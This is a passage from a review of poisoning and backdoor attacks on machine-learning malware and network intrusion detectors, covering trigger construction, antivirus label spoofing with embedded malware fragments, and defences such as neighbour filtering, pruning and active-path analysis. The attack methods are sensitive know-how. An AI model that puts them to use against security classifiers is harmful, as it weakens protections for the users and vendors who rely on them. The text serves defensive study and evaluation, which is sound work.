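Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, found a way to use many more features in a trigger, though on Android apps. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps, where each piece produces a particular feature, and inserted the right pieces to add the trigger to an app, instead of editing individual properties. Real code usually brings other features with it, so for each feature in the trigger they chose the piece that added the fewest others and counted those as part of the trigger too. They found usable code for 2,171 of the classifier's 10,000 features. Collecting it took 144 hours, but an attacker would have to do that only once.

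*Jigsaw Puzzle* also limits which malware the backdoor protects. Severi's trigger works for any malware that carries it, which changes the model substantially. Yang and colleagues trained a separate detector on thousands of clean and deliberately backdoored models, and it recognised models with Severi's backdoor fairly reliably. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, was 0.919, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Malware authors have little reason to protect their competitors, so Yang and colleagues searched for a trigger that works only in combination with traits that one author's programs already share.

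Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of an Android training set, about 100 apps. With triggers built from real code, the attack succeeded for 79 to 93% of the samples in three malware families. The same triggers also let through 4 to 42% of other malware. The detector that had recognised Severi's backdoor performed little better than chance against this one. Families that shared more traits with other malware were harder to protect selectively because the model had less information to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues used Android because a tool for harvesting code from Windows programs would have taken extensive engineering, so the 0.1% figure does not apply to Windows.

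*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer attack on Windows classifiers, changes the harmless files more thoroughly than earlier attacks do. A harmless program already has plenty of features that predict harmlessness, so a model that already classifies it correctly learns little about an added trigger. *RAMP* therefore alters harmless programs, without affecting how they run, until the current model scores them as suspicious, and then adds the trigger. During the next update, the trigger is the one feature these files share that fits their harmless label, so the model comes to rely on it. The method helped most at low poisoning rates. The attacker must be able to query the vendor's current model and see its scores. The experiments covered models that read a file's raw bytes and that the vendor updates instead of retraining from scratch.

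### Poison in a continuous feed

Dolejš and colleagues studied a pipeline that keeps taking in new files. Their attacker has public data and knows roughly which features the defender measures, but cannot see the defender's model, private training data or filter on incoming files. The attacker uses a substitute model trained on EMBER2024 to disguise malware by adding material from harmless programs. The attack damaged the model only when the disguised malware entered the training set labeled "harmless", so it is not a clean-label attack. With correct labels, the model's performance stayed stable.

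The model detected 94.7% of malware before the attack and 86.0% after training on a set containing 2.85% poisoned data with the lightest disguise. With heavier disguises and poisoning rates of 5 to 7%, it detected 93% or slightly more.

The other measurements make that drop look less alarming. The AUC hardly changed (0.992 both times, after rounding), so the model still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. But the threshold rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and false positives fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The mislabelled malware probably got high scores while counting as harmless, so the defender had to raise the threshold to keep apparent false alarms down. If so, setting the threshold on a small collection of trusted files would recover much of the lost detection. Dolejš and colleagues did not compare the models at equal false positive rates, which would have shown whether the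 higher threshold caused the drop.

Dolejš and colleagues propose a defence that filters new files with three models, which examine the distribution of bytes, the text and libraries, and the file's structure. A file enters the training set only if all three models agree about it. The filter caught 95.6% of the most heavily disguised files, and the structural model alone caught 94.2%. The filter also held back 15.5% of the clean data, which a vendor would have to review or discard. These clean files are probably the unusual ones from which a classifier has most to learn. The 95.6% figure is for a disguise that did little damage even without the filter. Dolejš and colleagues say that the lighter disguise was also highly detectable, but they give no comparable figure for it. The experiment used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

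Košťál and Jureček ran a larger test of the effect of wrong labels. They used five programs to automatically disguise tens of thousands of real malware samples and published the resulting 77,943 files, 44,347 sorted by malware family and 33,596 by type. They then trained EMBER-style models on ordinary data mixed with some of the disguised files, varying how many disguised files they added and what share of those had wrong labels.

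On the family-sorted files, the model missed 26.1% of disguised malware when its training data contained none. When mislabelled disguised files made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Its combined score for precision and detection on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases. Presumably the disguising programs leave similar marks on every file they alter, and the model learned to treat those marks as a sign that a file is harmless, much as it would learn a trigger.

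However, results on the family-sorted set overstate how well the unpoisoned model detects malware, because the set has only 17 families with many similar files. A model trained on it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the type-sorted set. Poisoning had a smaller effect on the more varied type-sorted data, because the unpoisoned model already missed 72.9% of the disguised malware there. Košťál and Jureček also did not check that the disguised files still worked.

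Retraining on the same files generally made the models better at detecting disguised malware when all the labels were correct or at most a tenth were wrong. On the family-sorted data, detection got worse once a fifth of the labels were wrong. An attacker who floods a feed with disguised malware therefore depends on labelling errors, and may otherwise improve the vendor's model.

### Why an attacker might not bother

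To poison 1% of the training data of a vendor that uses 100 million files, an attacker needs a million altered programs, each of which has to run and look harmless to every scanner. The attacker also cannot control which submissions the vendor picks. Joyce and colleagues drew a fixed number of files at random from each week's intake, so poisoned files would have to make up about 1% of the eligible files to make up 1% of the sample.

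Removing duplicates would probably not stop a careful attacker. Joyce and colleagues discarded any file that closely resembled one already chosen from the same week. That would eliminate most copies of a single poisoned program, but it would do much less against thousands of different programs that share only a trigger of 8 or 16 values. Altered versions of well-known software could also get through, because the check did not compare them with originals from earlier weeks. Severi and colleagues did not test their poison against such a check.

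Timing is a bigger problem for the attacker. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting the antivirus results that decided the labels, so a newly uploaded file could not influence a model for at least three months. The attacker may also be unable to predict when the model will next be retrained. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found that retraining only after detecting a change in the data loses little accuracy compared with retraining on a regular schedule, which gives vendors a reason to avoid fixed dates.

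A backdoor that gets into the model may not last either. The poison keeps working as long as it stays in the training data, but a vendor that trains only on recent files will eventually drop it. Redesigning the features can also break the trigger, as the move from 2,351 to 2,568 numbers between the EMBER versions might have done. And once another layer of protection catches some of the triggered malware, those files enter the training set labelled as malicious and start to counteract the poison. *Jigsaw Puzzle* tested a milder version of this, in which Yang and colleagues gave the defender two thirds of the target family's samples, correctly labelled but without the trigger. The backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time.

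Plain evasion avoids this wait. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and change the code until nothing detects it. They find out within minutes whether a disguise works, while an attacker with poisoned files in a feed finds out months later, and only by sending out malware that carries the trigger. The access that makes a backdoor practical also makes evasion easier. *RAMP* and the third row of the table both assume that the attacker can query the real model for scores, and someone who can do that can disguise malware against the current model.

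Severi and colleagues argue that a backdoor takes more work than evasion at the start, but that one trigger can then cover many different pieces of malware, whereas evasion must be repeated for each file. A backdoor would therefore suit a group that expects to release malware for years and has trouble getting past its targets' scanners. Košťál and Jureček found that most of the ten leading antivirus products they tested held up well against disguised files, even though more than nine in ten of the samples that the 2018 EMBER model had originally detected could get past it once disguised. It is unknown whether those products would resist poisoning equally well, because the backdoor experiments all used research models.

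## False malware labels from antivirus scanners

A clean-label backdoor uses correctly labeled files. An attacker can also make antivirus products flag a harmless file as malicious, which puts a false label into any training data built from their verdicts.

### How votes become labels

Few organisations can afford to have analysts label training files by hand, so most count how many commercial antivirus scanners on VirusTotal flag each file. Dataset builders choose how many scanners must flag a file before they label it malicious. Joyce and colleagues required five, while Anderson and Roth required more than 40.

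Voting works well when engines make their mistakes independently. If each of n engines wrongly flags a harmless file with probability p, the chance that the file collects at least t votes is

$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ votes})=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose 62 antivirus engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, independently of one another. If one vote is enough to label a file malicious, 46% of harmless files would be mislabelled. With a threshold of five votes, about 4 in 10,000 would be. But if four vendors copy whatever a fifth one flags, a single mistake by that vendor produces five votes, and at least 1 in 100 harmless files would be mislabelled.

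Engines can also make the same mistake without copying, because many of them have signatures for the same malware. A signature can be a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that practically no other file shares, or it can be a byte pattern. Checking for a byte pattern is fast because the engine doesn't work out whether the program ever uses those bytes. A harmless program that contains a piece of known malware can therefore match even if it never runs that piece. The engines are right that the malicious content is there, but the training set has one label for the whole program, and that label is wrong.

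### Microsoft's false alarms in 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service program and a small utility as malware. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and took Microsoft up to eight hours to correct, according to Jia and Batchelder's *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. A day earlier, someone had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of detection patterns used by Microsoft and other vendors.

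*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), a set of conference slides by the Microsoft researchers Batchelder and Jia, explains the mechanism. The attacker anonymously sent about 300 doctored files to VirusTotal, and many vendors passed them on and wrote signatures for them. Microsoft's software misidentified the files as disguised malware and also generated signatures. The files consisted almost entirely of ordinary code, so the software based a signature on some of that code, which the genuine programs also contained. From late April, the same attacker or another one sent about 2,000 junk files. Two crafted files also got into the set that the testing institute AV-Test used that August.

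These files corrupted a system that writes signatures, so the episode is not evidence of how much they would have changed a trained model. But false verdicts did spread from one company to another and harm customers within a day.

Batchelder and Jia did not say who was responsible. In 2015, anonymous former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that the company had doctored harmless files to make rivals' products raise false alarms. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, denied this and said the company had been a victim of such attacks itself. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted others' verdicts. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors* describes a 2010 case in which Kaspersky submitted 20 harmless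 files to VirusTotal and called this an experiment. There is reasonable evidence that vendors tested one another, but the claim of deliberate sabotage rests on anonymous sources.

### The VirusTotal incident

The US research non-profit MITRE records the best-known case involving machine learning as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. McAfee's threat researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family (malware that locks up a victim's data for payment) and traced it to many samples that had arrived on a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, shared 74 to 98% of their code and had the same compile time (the recorded moment a program was built). Somebody had used a program that automatically rewrites code to make many variants of one piece of ransomware. Most of the variants would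 not run, but several vendors still classified them as that ransomware.

The entry also states, without giving evidence, that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. MITRE lists the culprit as unknown, gives only a year for the date and cites no references. The entry does not identify the ransomware, give the number of samples or name a model whose accuracy changed. The first version, *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020), credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee and tells nearly the same story, so the public record has hardly grown since.

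The motive is also uncertain, because a malware author clumsily testing disguises against public scanners would have produced much the same evidence. If the variants did enter a training set, they would have given one family too much weight and taught the model to associate broken files with it, though a filter for near-duplicates would probably have removed many of them. The incident is good evidence that somebody flooded a shared source and that vendors labelled the files automatically, but weak evidence that a model was harmed.

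### A false label for an Android app

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on Android malware detectors and measured its effect on trained models. They call the technique label spoofing and their version AndroVenom. They believed they were the first to analyse label spoofing, although the Microsoft slides describe the same trick with Windows files.

Researchers commonly take harmless Android apps from Google Play, which vets them, and malicious ones from VirusTotal. An attacker exploits this by adding a small piece of well-known malware to a harmless app and uploading the result. The app never runs the added fragment. Antivirus engines read it, but feature extractors, the programs that turn an app into numbers for a model, skip it, so it is missing from the model's input.

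The altered app therefore gives the model the same features as the original, but its label has changed from harmless to malicious. Ordinary label flipping requires the attacker to control the label, whereas here the antivirus engines supply it.

Android apps are archives, so adding a file means unpacking and rebuilding them. Lan and colleagues successfully rebuilt 20,284 of 20,769 harmless apps. They uploaded 160 apps containing malware fragments to VirusTotal, and every app was flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. Software that reconciles the names used by different engines also assigned each app to the same malware family as its fragment. As a control, the researchers uploaded all 20,284 apps rebuilt without a fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. This is strong evidence that the fragments caused the detections.

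Whether 13 votes are enough to label an app malicious depends on the labeling rule. Thirteen is well above Joyce and colleagues' threshold of five. Under Anderson and Roth's rule, the apps would get no label, because they have too few votes to count as malicious and too many to count as harmless. A threshold of 20 would exclude nearly all of the 160 apps, but two altered apps that Lan and colleagues describe separately drew 22 votes each.

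A wait like Joyce and colleagues' 90 days before collecting the votes could also weaken the attack by giving vendors time to correct their mistakes. Lan and colleagues marked their uploads as research samples and had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps afterwards, so nobody knows how many votes would have remained.

In a separate offline test, nine Android antivirus products scanned 19,067 altered apps, and every app received at least one flag. A single flag would not usually be enough to label an app malicious, but it could still stop a user from installing the app.

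### Making the detector worse

The researchers simulated the model poisoning on their own computers to avoid further contaminating a shared source. For the availability attack, they relabeled randomly chosen harmless apps in the training set as malicious. Relabeling is a fair substitute for using real altered apps because the fragment leaves the features unchanged, but it assumes the attacker has already got the apps into the training set.

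The large experiment used about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. A poisoning rate of 1% meant 328 mislabelled apps. Lan and colleagues tried three established sets of features. Drebin records the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. MaMaDroid measures how often one kind of call follows another, and MalScan measures how central each function is in a map of the calls between functions. They used MaMaDroid and MalScan with a random forest, which combines many separately trained decision trees.

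The table shows the share of malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over ten runs.

| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 78.1% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 48.1% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 14.7% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 53.0% | 40.8% |
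| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

Detection falls because training on the mislabelled apps makes the model give higher scores to similar harmless apps. The defender then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, so the model misses malware with middling scores.

These figures are unstable because the false positive limit is so strict. Each test set contained about 4,150 harmless apps, so a 0.1% limit allows only about four false alarms, and a few odd apps can shift the threshold a lot. The neural network's detection rate fell by 11.6 points at 1% poisoning, which is plausible but uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 13.5 points. The collapse at 5% poisoning is much clearer. The boosted trees lost only 1.3 points at 1% poisoning, which could easily be chance.

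At a looser false positive rate of 1%, 1% poisoned samples reduced the neural network's detection rate from 90.3% to 88.3% and the boosted trees' rate from 96.5% to 96.0%. The paper's abstract describes denial of service with as little as 1% poisoned samples, but these results support that description only for the neural network at the stricter false positive rate.

If detection is held at 95%, 1% poisoning would raise the neural network's false alarms from about 2,100 to 2,800 per 100,000 harmless apps scanned, and the boosted trees' from about 600 to 700. Lan and colleagues suggest that the trees cope better because each new tree corrects earlier errors, but they did not test this explanation. A defender who already uses boosted trees would lose little unless the attacker could poison far more than 1% of the data.

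### Getting one app flagged

The targeted attack is aimed at one harmless app, perhaps a competitor's, and needs much less poisoned data. The attacker makes several slightly different copies of the app and gets antivirus engines to label them malicious. After training on these labels, the model classifies the small region of feature space around the copies as malicious, and the genuine app falls inside it.

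Lan and colleagues chose TikTok as the target. With Drebin features and a 1% false positive rate, five variants, or 0.015% of the training data, made the linear model and the boosted trees flag the genuine app in every run, and the neural network flag it in 80% of runs. (According to the paper's text, five variants fooled all three models, but its table gives the lower figure.) Overall detection hardly changed.

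At a 0.1% false positive rate, the results with Drebin features were quite different. The linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants. The boosted trees did not flag it with five variants, but flagged it in half the runs with 50 and in all runs with 500. The attack's success rate against the neural network varied between 20% and 60% with no clear trend. Five variants were still enough for the attack to succeed in 90% of runs against the MaMaDroid model and 80% against the MalScan model. Those models detected only 56% and 65% of malware at that setting, so a vendor might well choose one that detects more.

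This simulation is further from a real attack than the relabelling was. The TikTok variants were rows of numbers, and nobody built or uploaded the apps. For Drebin, each variant had one extra feature, which an attacker could plausibly produce by adding code that never runs. For MaMaDroid, the researchers added 0.1 to one of the probabilities that describe which call comes next. In a real app, other probabilities would have to fall, because the probabilities of all the calls that can follow a given call must add up to 1.

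It is also unclear how much effect five variants would have in a much larger training set. A vendor with 100 million files may hold many genuine versions of a popular app, all labelled harmless, which would push the model towards classifying the app as harmless. Small developers are probably more at risk, since a vendor may have few or no copies of their apps.

### Why checking the neighbours failed

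Lan and colleagues tried a defence called Deep k-NN. For each training sample, it finds the k most similar samples, its nearest neighbours, and removes the sample if most of them have a different label. It should remove a harmless app falsely labelled as malware if most of the app's neighbours are correctly labelled harmless apps.

The targeted attack gets around this because its variants are neighbours of one another. In a tight cluster of m variants, each one has m − 1 others close by, and all have the same false label. Majority voting keeps them if

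$$m-1>\frac{k}{2}$$

Three falsely labelled variants are enough to win the vote when k is 3, and seven are enough when k is 11. The experiment used 100 variants. A defender could outvote a cluster that large by setting k above 200, but this might also remove genuine malware. The families in the dataset had only 100 to 114 samples each, so a family that resembled harmless apps could also be outvoted. The defence might also remove a genuine copy of TikTok from the training data, since its neighbours would be the falsely labelled variants.

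The next table gives results for k = 11 at a 0.1% false positive rate. The detection figures come from models trained on clean data, and the TikTok figures from models trained with 100 variants.

| Features and model | Malware detected, no defence | Malware detected, with defence | Runs flagging TikTok, no defence | Runs flagging TikTok, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, boosted trees | 88.2% | 72.6% | 80% | 0% |
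| Drebin, linear model | 57.0% | 60.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 51.9% | 57.0% | 30% | 80% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 58.9% | 12.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalScan, random forest | 66.8% | 14.3% | 100% | 0% |

In the three cases where the defence stopped the attack, it also made the model much worse at detecting malware. The two random forests probably stopped flagging TikTok mainly because they now flagged very little at that threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, all five models still flagged TikTok in 90 to 100% of runs with the defence in place.

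Deep k-NN had mixed results against the availability attack, where it should do better because the mislabelled apps are scattered among correctly labelled ones. With 10% poisoning, k = 11 and the strict threshold, it raised the neural network's detection by 20 points but lowered the boosted trees' detection by 20 points. Lan and colleagues suspect that removing samples changed the mix of training data in a way that hurts tree models. The later section *Methods for finding poisoned training data* covers other filters.

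### Allow-lists and other remedies

Every Android app carries its developer's digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who issued it. This is unrelated to the malware signatures that antivirus engines search for. Changing the app invalidates the developer's signature, so an attacker has to sign the altered copy with a different key. A vendor could therefore keep an allow-list of trusted developers' signatures and never flag an app that carries one. This would protect the genuine TikTok app even if a poisoned model gave it a high score.

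The model would remain poisoned, though, and developers missing from the list would get no protection. Using the list to clean training data is harder. A vendor could discard supposed copies of listed apps that have the wrong signature, but criminals also hide real malware in altered copies of popular apps, so the vendor would lose useful examples. Attackers could also still write harmless apps of their own and add fragments to them. Lists based on reputation are also vulnerable to manipulation. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018), a presentation on Microsoft's defences, describes fake traffic designed to build a reputation quickly for a digital certificate, the credential behind such a signature.

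Requiring more votes would exclude some altered apps, but also real malware that few engines recognise. Automatic label correction also has limits. *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that a leading method reduces random errors effectively but does worse on the errors VirusTotal makes with newly emerging malware. Those errors label malware as harmless, the opposite of an attacker's false malware labels. They still give reason to doubt methods tested only on random errors, because an attacker's false labels aren't random either.

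Lan and colleagues propose two defenses but tested neither. The first is to extend the features to the parts of an app that extractors now ignore. The model could then learn to associate the fragment with the malware label, and would be less likely to flag the genuine app, which lacks it. An attacker might respond by finding another place that extractors do not read. The second is to look for apps with nearly identical features but conflicting labels. This check is well suited to detecting the attack because an altered app has the same features as its original, but it works only if the vendor also holds the original.

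Neither remedy stops the engines from issuing false verdicts. After the 2013 attack, Microsoft programmed its systems to recognise doctored harmless files and stopped giving automatic credit for other vendors' detections. Batchelder and Jia also wanted companies to state where the samples they share came from, which would make it easier to question files that nobody had seen outside VirusTotal. Such rules help only if enough vendors adopt them. Lan and colleagues' altered apps were flagged by 13 engines on average, which suggests that many engines still flag a file because of a fragment alone.

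## Backdoors in network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector reads records of traffic between computers and raises an alarm when they resemble an attack. In research datasets, the labels usually come from the people who staged the attacks rather than from antivirus products. An outsider would find these labels hard to falsify, but recent experiments suggest that an attacker who could do so would need to alter very few records.

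### What a flow record contains

Computers split the data they send into packets. Many detectors analyse flows instead of the packets' contents. Each flow is a summary of one exchange between two machines. CICFlowMeter, a widely used program for producing these summaries, treats the sender of the first packet as the source, and counts that machine's packets as forward and the replies as backward. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the web page of a popular dataset, lists more than 80 features that the program calculates for each flow.

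Suppose a client sends packets at 0, 0.4 and 2.0 seconds, and a server replies at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.9 seconds. The flow lasts 2.0 seconds, its longest gap is 1.4 seconds, and its rate is three packets per second. The gaps between forward packets add up to 2.0 seconds and those between backward packets to 1.8. For n packets at times t₁ to tₙ:

$$\text{duration}=t_n-t_1 \qquad \text{packet rate}=\frac{n}{t_n-t_1} \qquad \text{longest gap}=\max_k\,(t_{k+1}-t_k)$$

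Attacks show up in these numbers. Slowloris, which ties up a web server by sending it incomplete requests at regular intervals, produces long flows with few packets. A flood of requests produces high rates or huge numbers of short flows. Many classifiers that use these numbers are neural networks, which pass the values through layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The last layer gives a probability for each class of traffic.

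### A backdoor in about 130 flows

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network with five hidden layers, the first with 512 neurons and the last with 32. They used the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, for which 50 machines attacked a simulated organisation with 420 computers and 30 servers. The dataset contains about 16.2 million flows from ten days, about 17% of them attacks. Each poisoned flow carried the trigger in one feature, such as its duration. The trigger was meant to make the neural network classify attacks as harmless.

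The headline poisoning rate is 0.001%. If the training set was 80% of all the flows, that is 130 poisoned flows out of 13 million. The true number is probably a little lower, because the researchers first removed invalid records. The count also depends on how software divides traffic into flows. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* page lists 20.1 million flows from the same raw traffic, and poisoning 0.001% of an 80% share of those would mean 161 flows.

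At that rate, though, the backdoor was not always reliable. For password guessing, only 28% of attack flows with the trigger passed as harmless at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. The success rate rose to 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%, or about 650 poisoned flows. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed.

Timing features made better backdoor triggers than packet rates. Averaged over four kinds of attack, triggers in the total time between packets or in the longest gap came close to full success at the lowest poisoning rates, while triggers in packet rates needed considerably more poison. Spelter and colleagues do not test why, but one possible reason is that very short flows already have extreme rates (two packets a microsecond apart make two million per second), so many flows in the clean data contradict a trigger based on an unusual rate. This would also explain why triggers that combined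 two packet rates approached 100% success even at the lowest poisoning rates, since a particular pair of rates is much rarer than either rate alone.

As with program files, real traffic may not allow such triggers. Changing only a flow's duration in a table breaks the rule linking duration to packet count and rate. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of evasion, measures how often its alterations break such rules and repeats the experiment with the rules enforced. Spelter and colleagues describe no such check. An attacker can lengthen a flow by waiting between packets, but this also changes several other features.

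### Searching for the trigger one feature at a time

A defender who suspects a backdoor doesn't know which feature carries it. Spelter and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Take attack flows that the model recognises and alter a single feature, by adding an amount to it, by replacing it with a fixed value, or by copying values from harmless flows.
2. Record the smallest change that makes the model call most of the flows harmless (80%, for example), and the highest success rate that any of the three alterations achieves.
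3. Repeat this for every feature.
4. Train a reference model of the same design on a small set of trusted data, using distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's behaviour. Run the same search on it.
5. Rank the features by how much the two models differ.

The reference model is necessary because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When the researchers poisoned the backward packet rate and searched only the poisoned model, that feature ranked 21st. Triggering the backdoor took a change of 4.0 on the search's scale, while a change of 0.48 in an unpoisoned timing feature made the model misclassify 80% of flows.

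The ranking combines two differences between the models. For feature i, let d be the difference in the smallest sufficient change and a the difference in the highest success rate, each divided by the largest such difference for any feature. Then

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{d_i+a_i+\sqrt{d_i^2+a_i^2}}{3}$$

When flow duration was poisoned, it had the largest difference on the first measure, so d was 1. Its difference on the second measure was 88% of the largest. Its score was 1.070.

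| Poisoned feature | Its score | Its rank | Best score of any other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | 1.070 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Backward packet rate | 0.986 | 1 | not reported |
| Total time between backward packets | 0.889 | 2 | 0.914 |

Spelter and colleagues call the separation "unambiguous", but in the last row the backward packet rate ranked above the feature they had poisoned. The two features are related, since slower replies mean both longer gaps and a lower rate. An analyst who checked the top two would have found the trigger, but an automatic clean-up that acted only on the top feature would have targeted the wrong one.

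The formula gives a 1 to whichever feature differs most on one measure, so that feature scores at least 0.667 even if it doesn't differ at all on the other measure. A clean model compared with its reference would therefore also have a top feature with a score between 0.667 and the maximum of 1.138. The ranking can help locate a backdoor, but it can't show that one exists unless the defender knows what scores clean models usually get, which the paper doesn't report. The published rankings also cover only single-feature triggers. A trigger that works only when two features change together might not show up in a search that changes one at a time.

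### Removing the backdoor

Once defenders know the trigger, they can delete or correct the training flows that carry it and train a new model. Spelter and colleagues propose this but report no results. They tested a different remedy that doesn't need the original training data. It compares how strongly each neuron responds to flows with and without the trigger, then switches off neurons one by one, starting with those whose responses differ most, until the backdoor stops working. A short round of training on clean, previously unseen flows then repairs some of the damage to normal performance.

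The table gives the results for password guessing. The flow counts again assume 13 million training flows.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned flows | Success before pruning | Success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 6,500 | 100% | 1% |

The exception is at 0.005%, the lowest rate in the table at which the backdoor always worked. Spelter and colleagues think this threshold matters, but they report one figure per rate and don't show how much results varied between runs, so chance could also explain the exception. A defender would not know the poisoning rate in advance and would have to retest the trigger after pruning anyway.

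### Following the active paths

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, look for the trigger inside the network. A neuron that outputs zero has no effect on the neurons after it. For any single flow, the remaining neurons form active paths from the features to the output, and along these paths the network only multiplies and adds. Its output, before conversion to a probability, is therefore a simple weighted sum:

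$$h(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

The weights β depend on which neurons the flow activates. Each product βⱼxⱼ is feature j's contribution to the verdict on that flow. The method groups flows with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one. If a small group is classified as harmless mainly because of one odd feature, an analyst should inspect that group.

The attacker in this study can insert the trigger and change labels, for example by uploading a poisoned copy of a dataset to a popular hosting site or by bribing the people who label data. The trigger was in the packets' time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. The highest value in any clean flow was between 62 and 64, and the researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the data. In the analysis, one group contained 3,233 flows, all with the value 66, and the larger group had only three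 such flows.

The method removes the backdoor without retraining. It finds paths that the suspicious group uses more than 50 times and sets the weights leading into them from the trigger feature to zero.

| Trigger | Triggered attacks detected, before | After | Ordinary attacks detected, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest time-to-live | 5.19% | 90.91% | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Highest and lowest time-to-live | 0.00% | 90.48% | 90.91% | 90.91% |

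The recovery was nearly complete, but this backdoor was easy to find. No clean flow had a value of 66, so counting the values would have exposed it. The poisoning rate was also a thousand times Spelter and colleagues' 0.001%. At 0.001%, this dataset of 1.9 million flows would contain about 19 poisoned flows, too few to use any path more than 50 times. Høyheim and colleagues add that the contrast between the groups shrank when the trigger used two features, so larger triggers may be harder to find.

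The two methods suit defenders with different data. The active-paths method doesn't need trusted data, but it does need data that contain the trigger. Spelter and colleagues' search works without any examples of the trigger but needs trusted data for the reference model.

Yudin and colleagues propose a check for detectors already in service. It adds random noise to each incoming sample and measures how much the model's output changes. Noise tends to break a trigger, so the output should change more for a triggered sample than for an unusual but genuine one. The noise must be strong enough to break the trigger but not so strong that it disturbs the verdicts on every sample.

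### Faults in the benchmark data

Spelter and colleagues' clean model repeatedly confused password guessing with denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server. They suggest that the two have partly overlapping features. A fault in the data is a likely cause. According to *NetSentry* (2022), CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains a faulty recording of one attack of each kind, with only packets that request or abort a connection. Flows from these two attacks would therefore look much the same.

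Other faults affect the features that seemed most vulnerable. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists users' reports of incorrectly constructed flows, incoherent timestamps and wrong labels in this dataset and its 2017 predecessor. The flow and timestamp errors directly distort durations and gaps. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reviewed both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. A corrected version exists, but Spelter and colleagues cite the original.

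The traffic is also too uniform. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven benchmarks and found attacks on closed ports and millions of near-duplicate flows. In the 2017 dataset, every denial-of-service attack requested the same web page, so the total size of 97% of the replies was within 1% of 11,595 bytes. A simple model with three features matched a specialised neural network on this data. Flood and colleagues expect the 2018 version to be similar.

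Uniform data probably make poisoning look easier than it is. Almost any value outside a few narrow ranges is rare enough to be a strong trigger, and a model may need only 130 examples to learn it. A real network has odd devices, slow connections and misconfigured software, some of which would produce the trigger's values by accident. The 0.001% figure needs testing on corrected data and on real traffic before anyone relies on it.

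Such quirks can also mislead a search for backdoors. In UNSW-NB15, another of the seven benchmarks, Flood and colleagues could separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy using only the protocol and the time-to-live. A clean model trained on that data could depend on time-to-live as heavily as Høyheim and colleagues' poisoned model did. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong accidental correlation, and they leave that judgement to the analyst.

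### Who could supply both the flows and the labels

An outsider can quickly produce 130 connections, but getting the wrong label onto them is difficult. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity labelled its flows using the attack schedule and the addresses, ports and protocols, so nobody outside the project chose the labels. Spelter and colleagues assume an attacker with limited control over the training data, but do not explain how the attacker would add altered flows and suitable labels to it. Høyheim and colleagues describe a more concrete route, a poisoned download, but it works only if the victim trains on public data and doesn't compare the file with the original.

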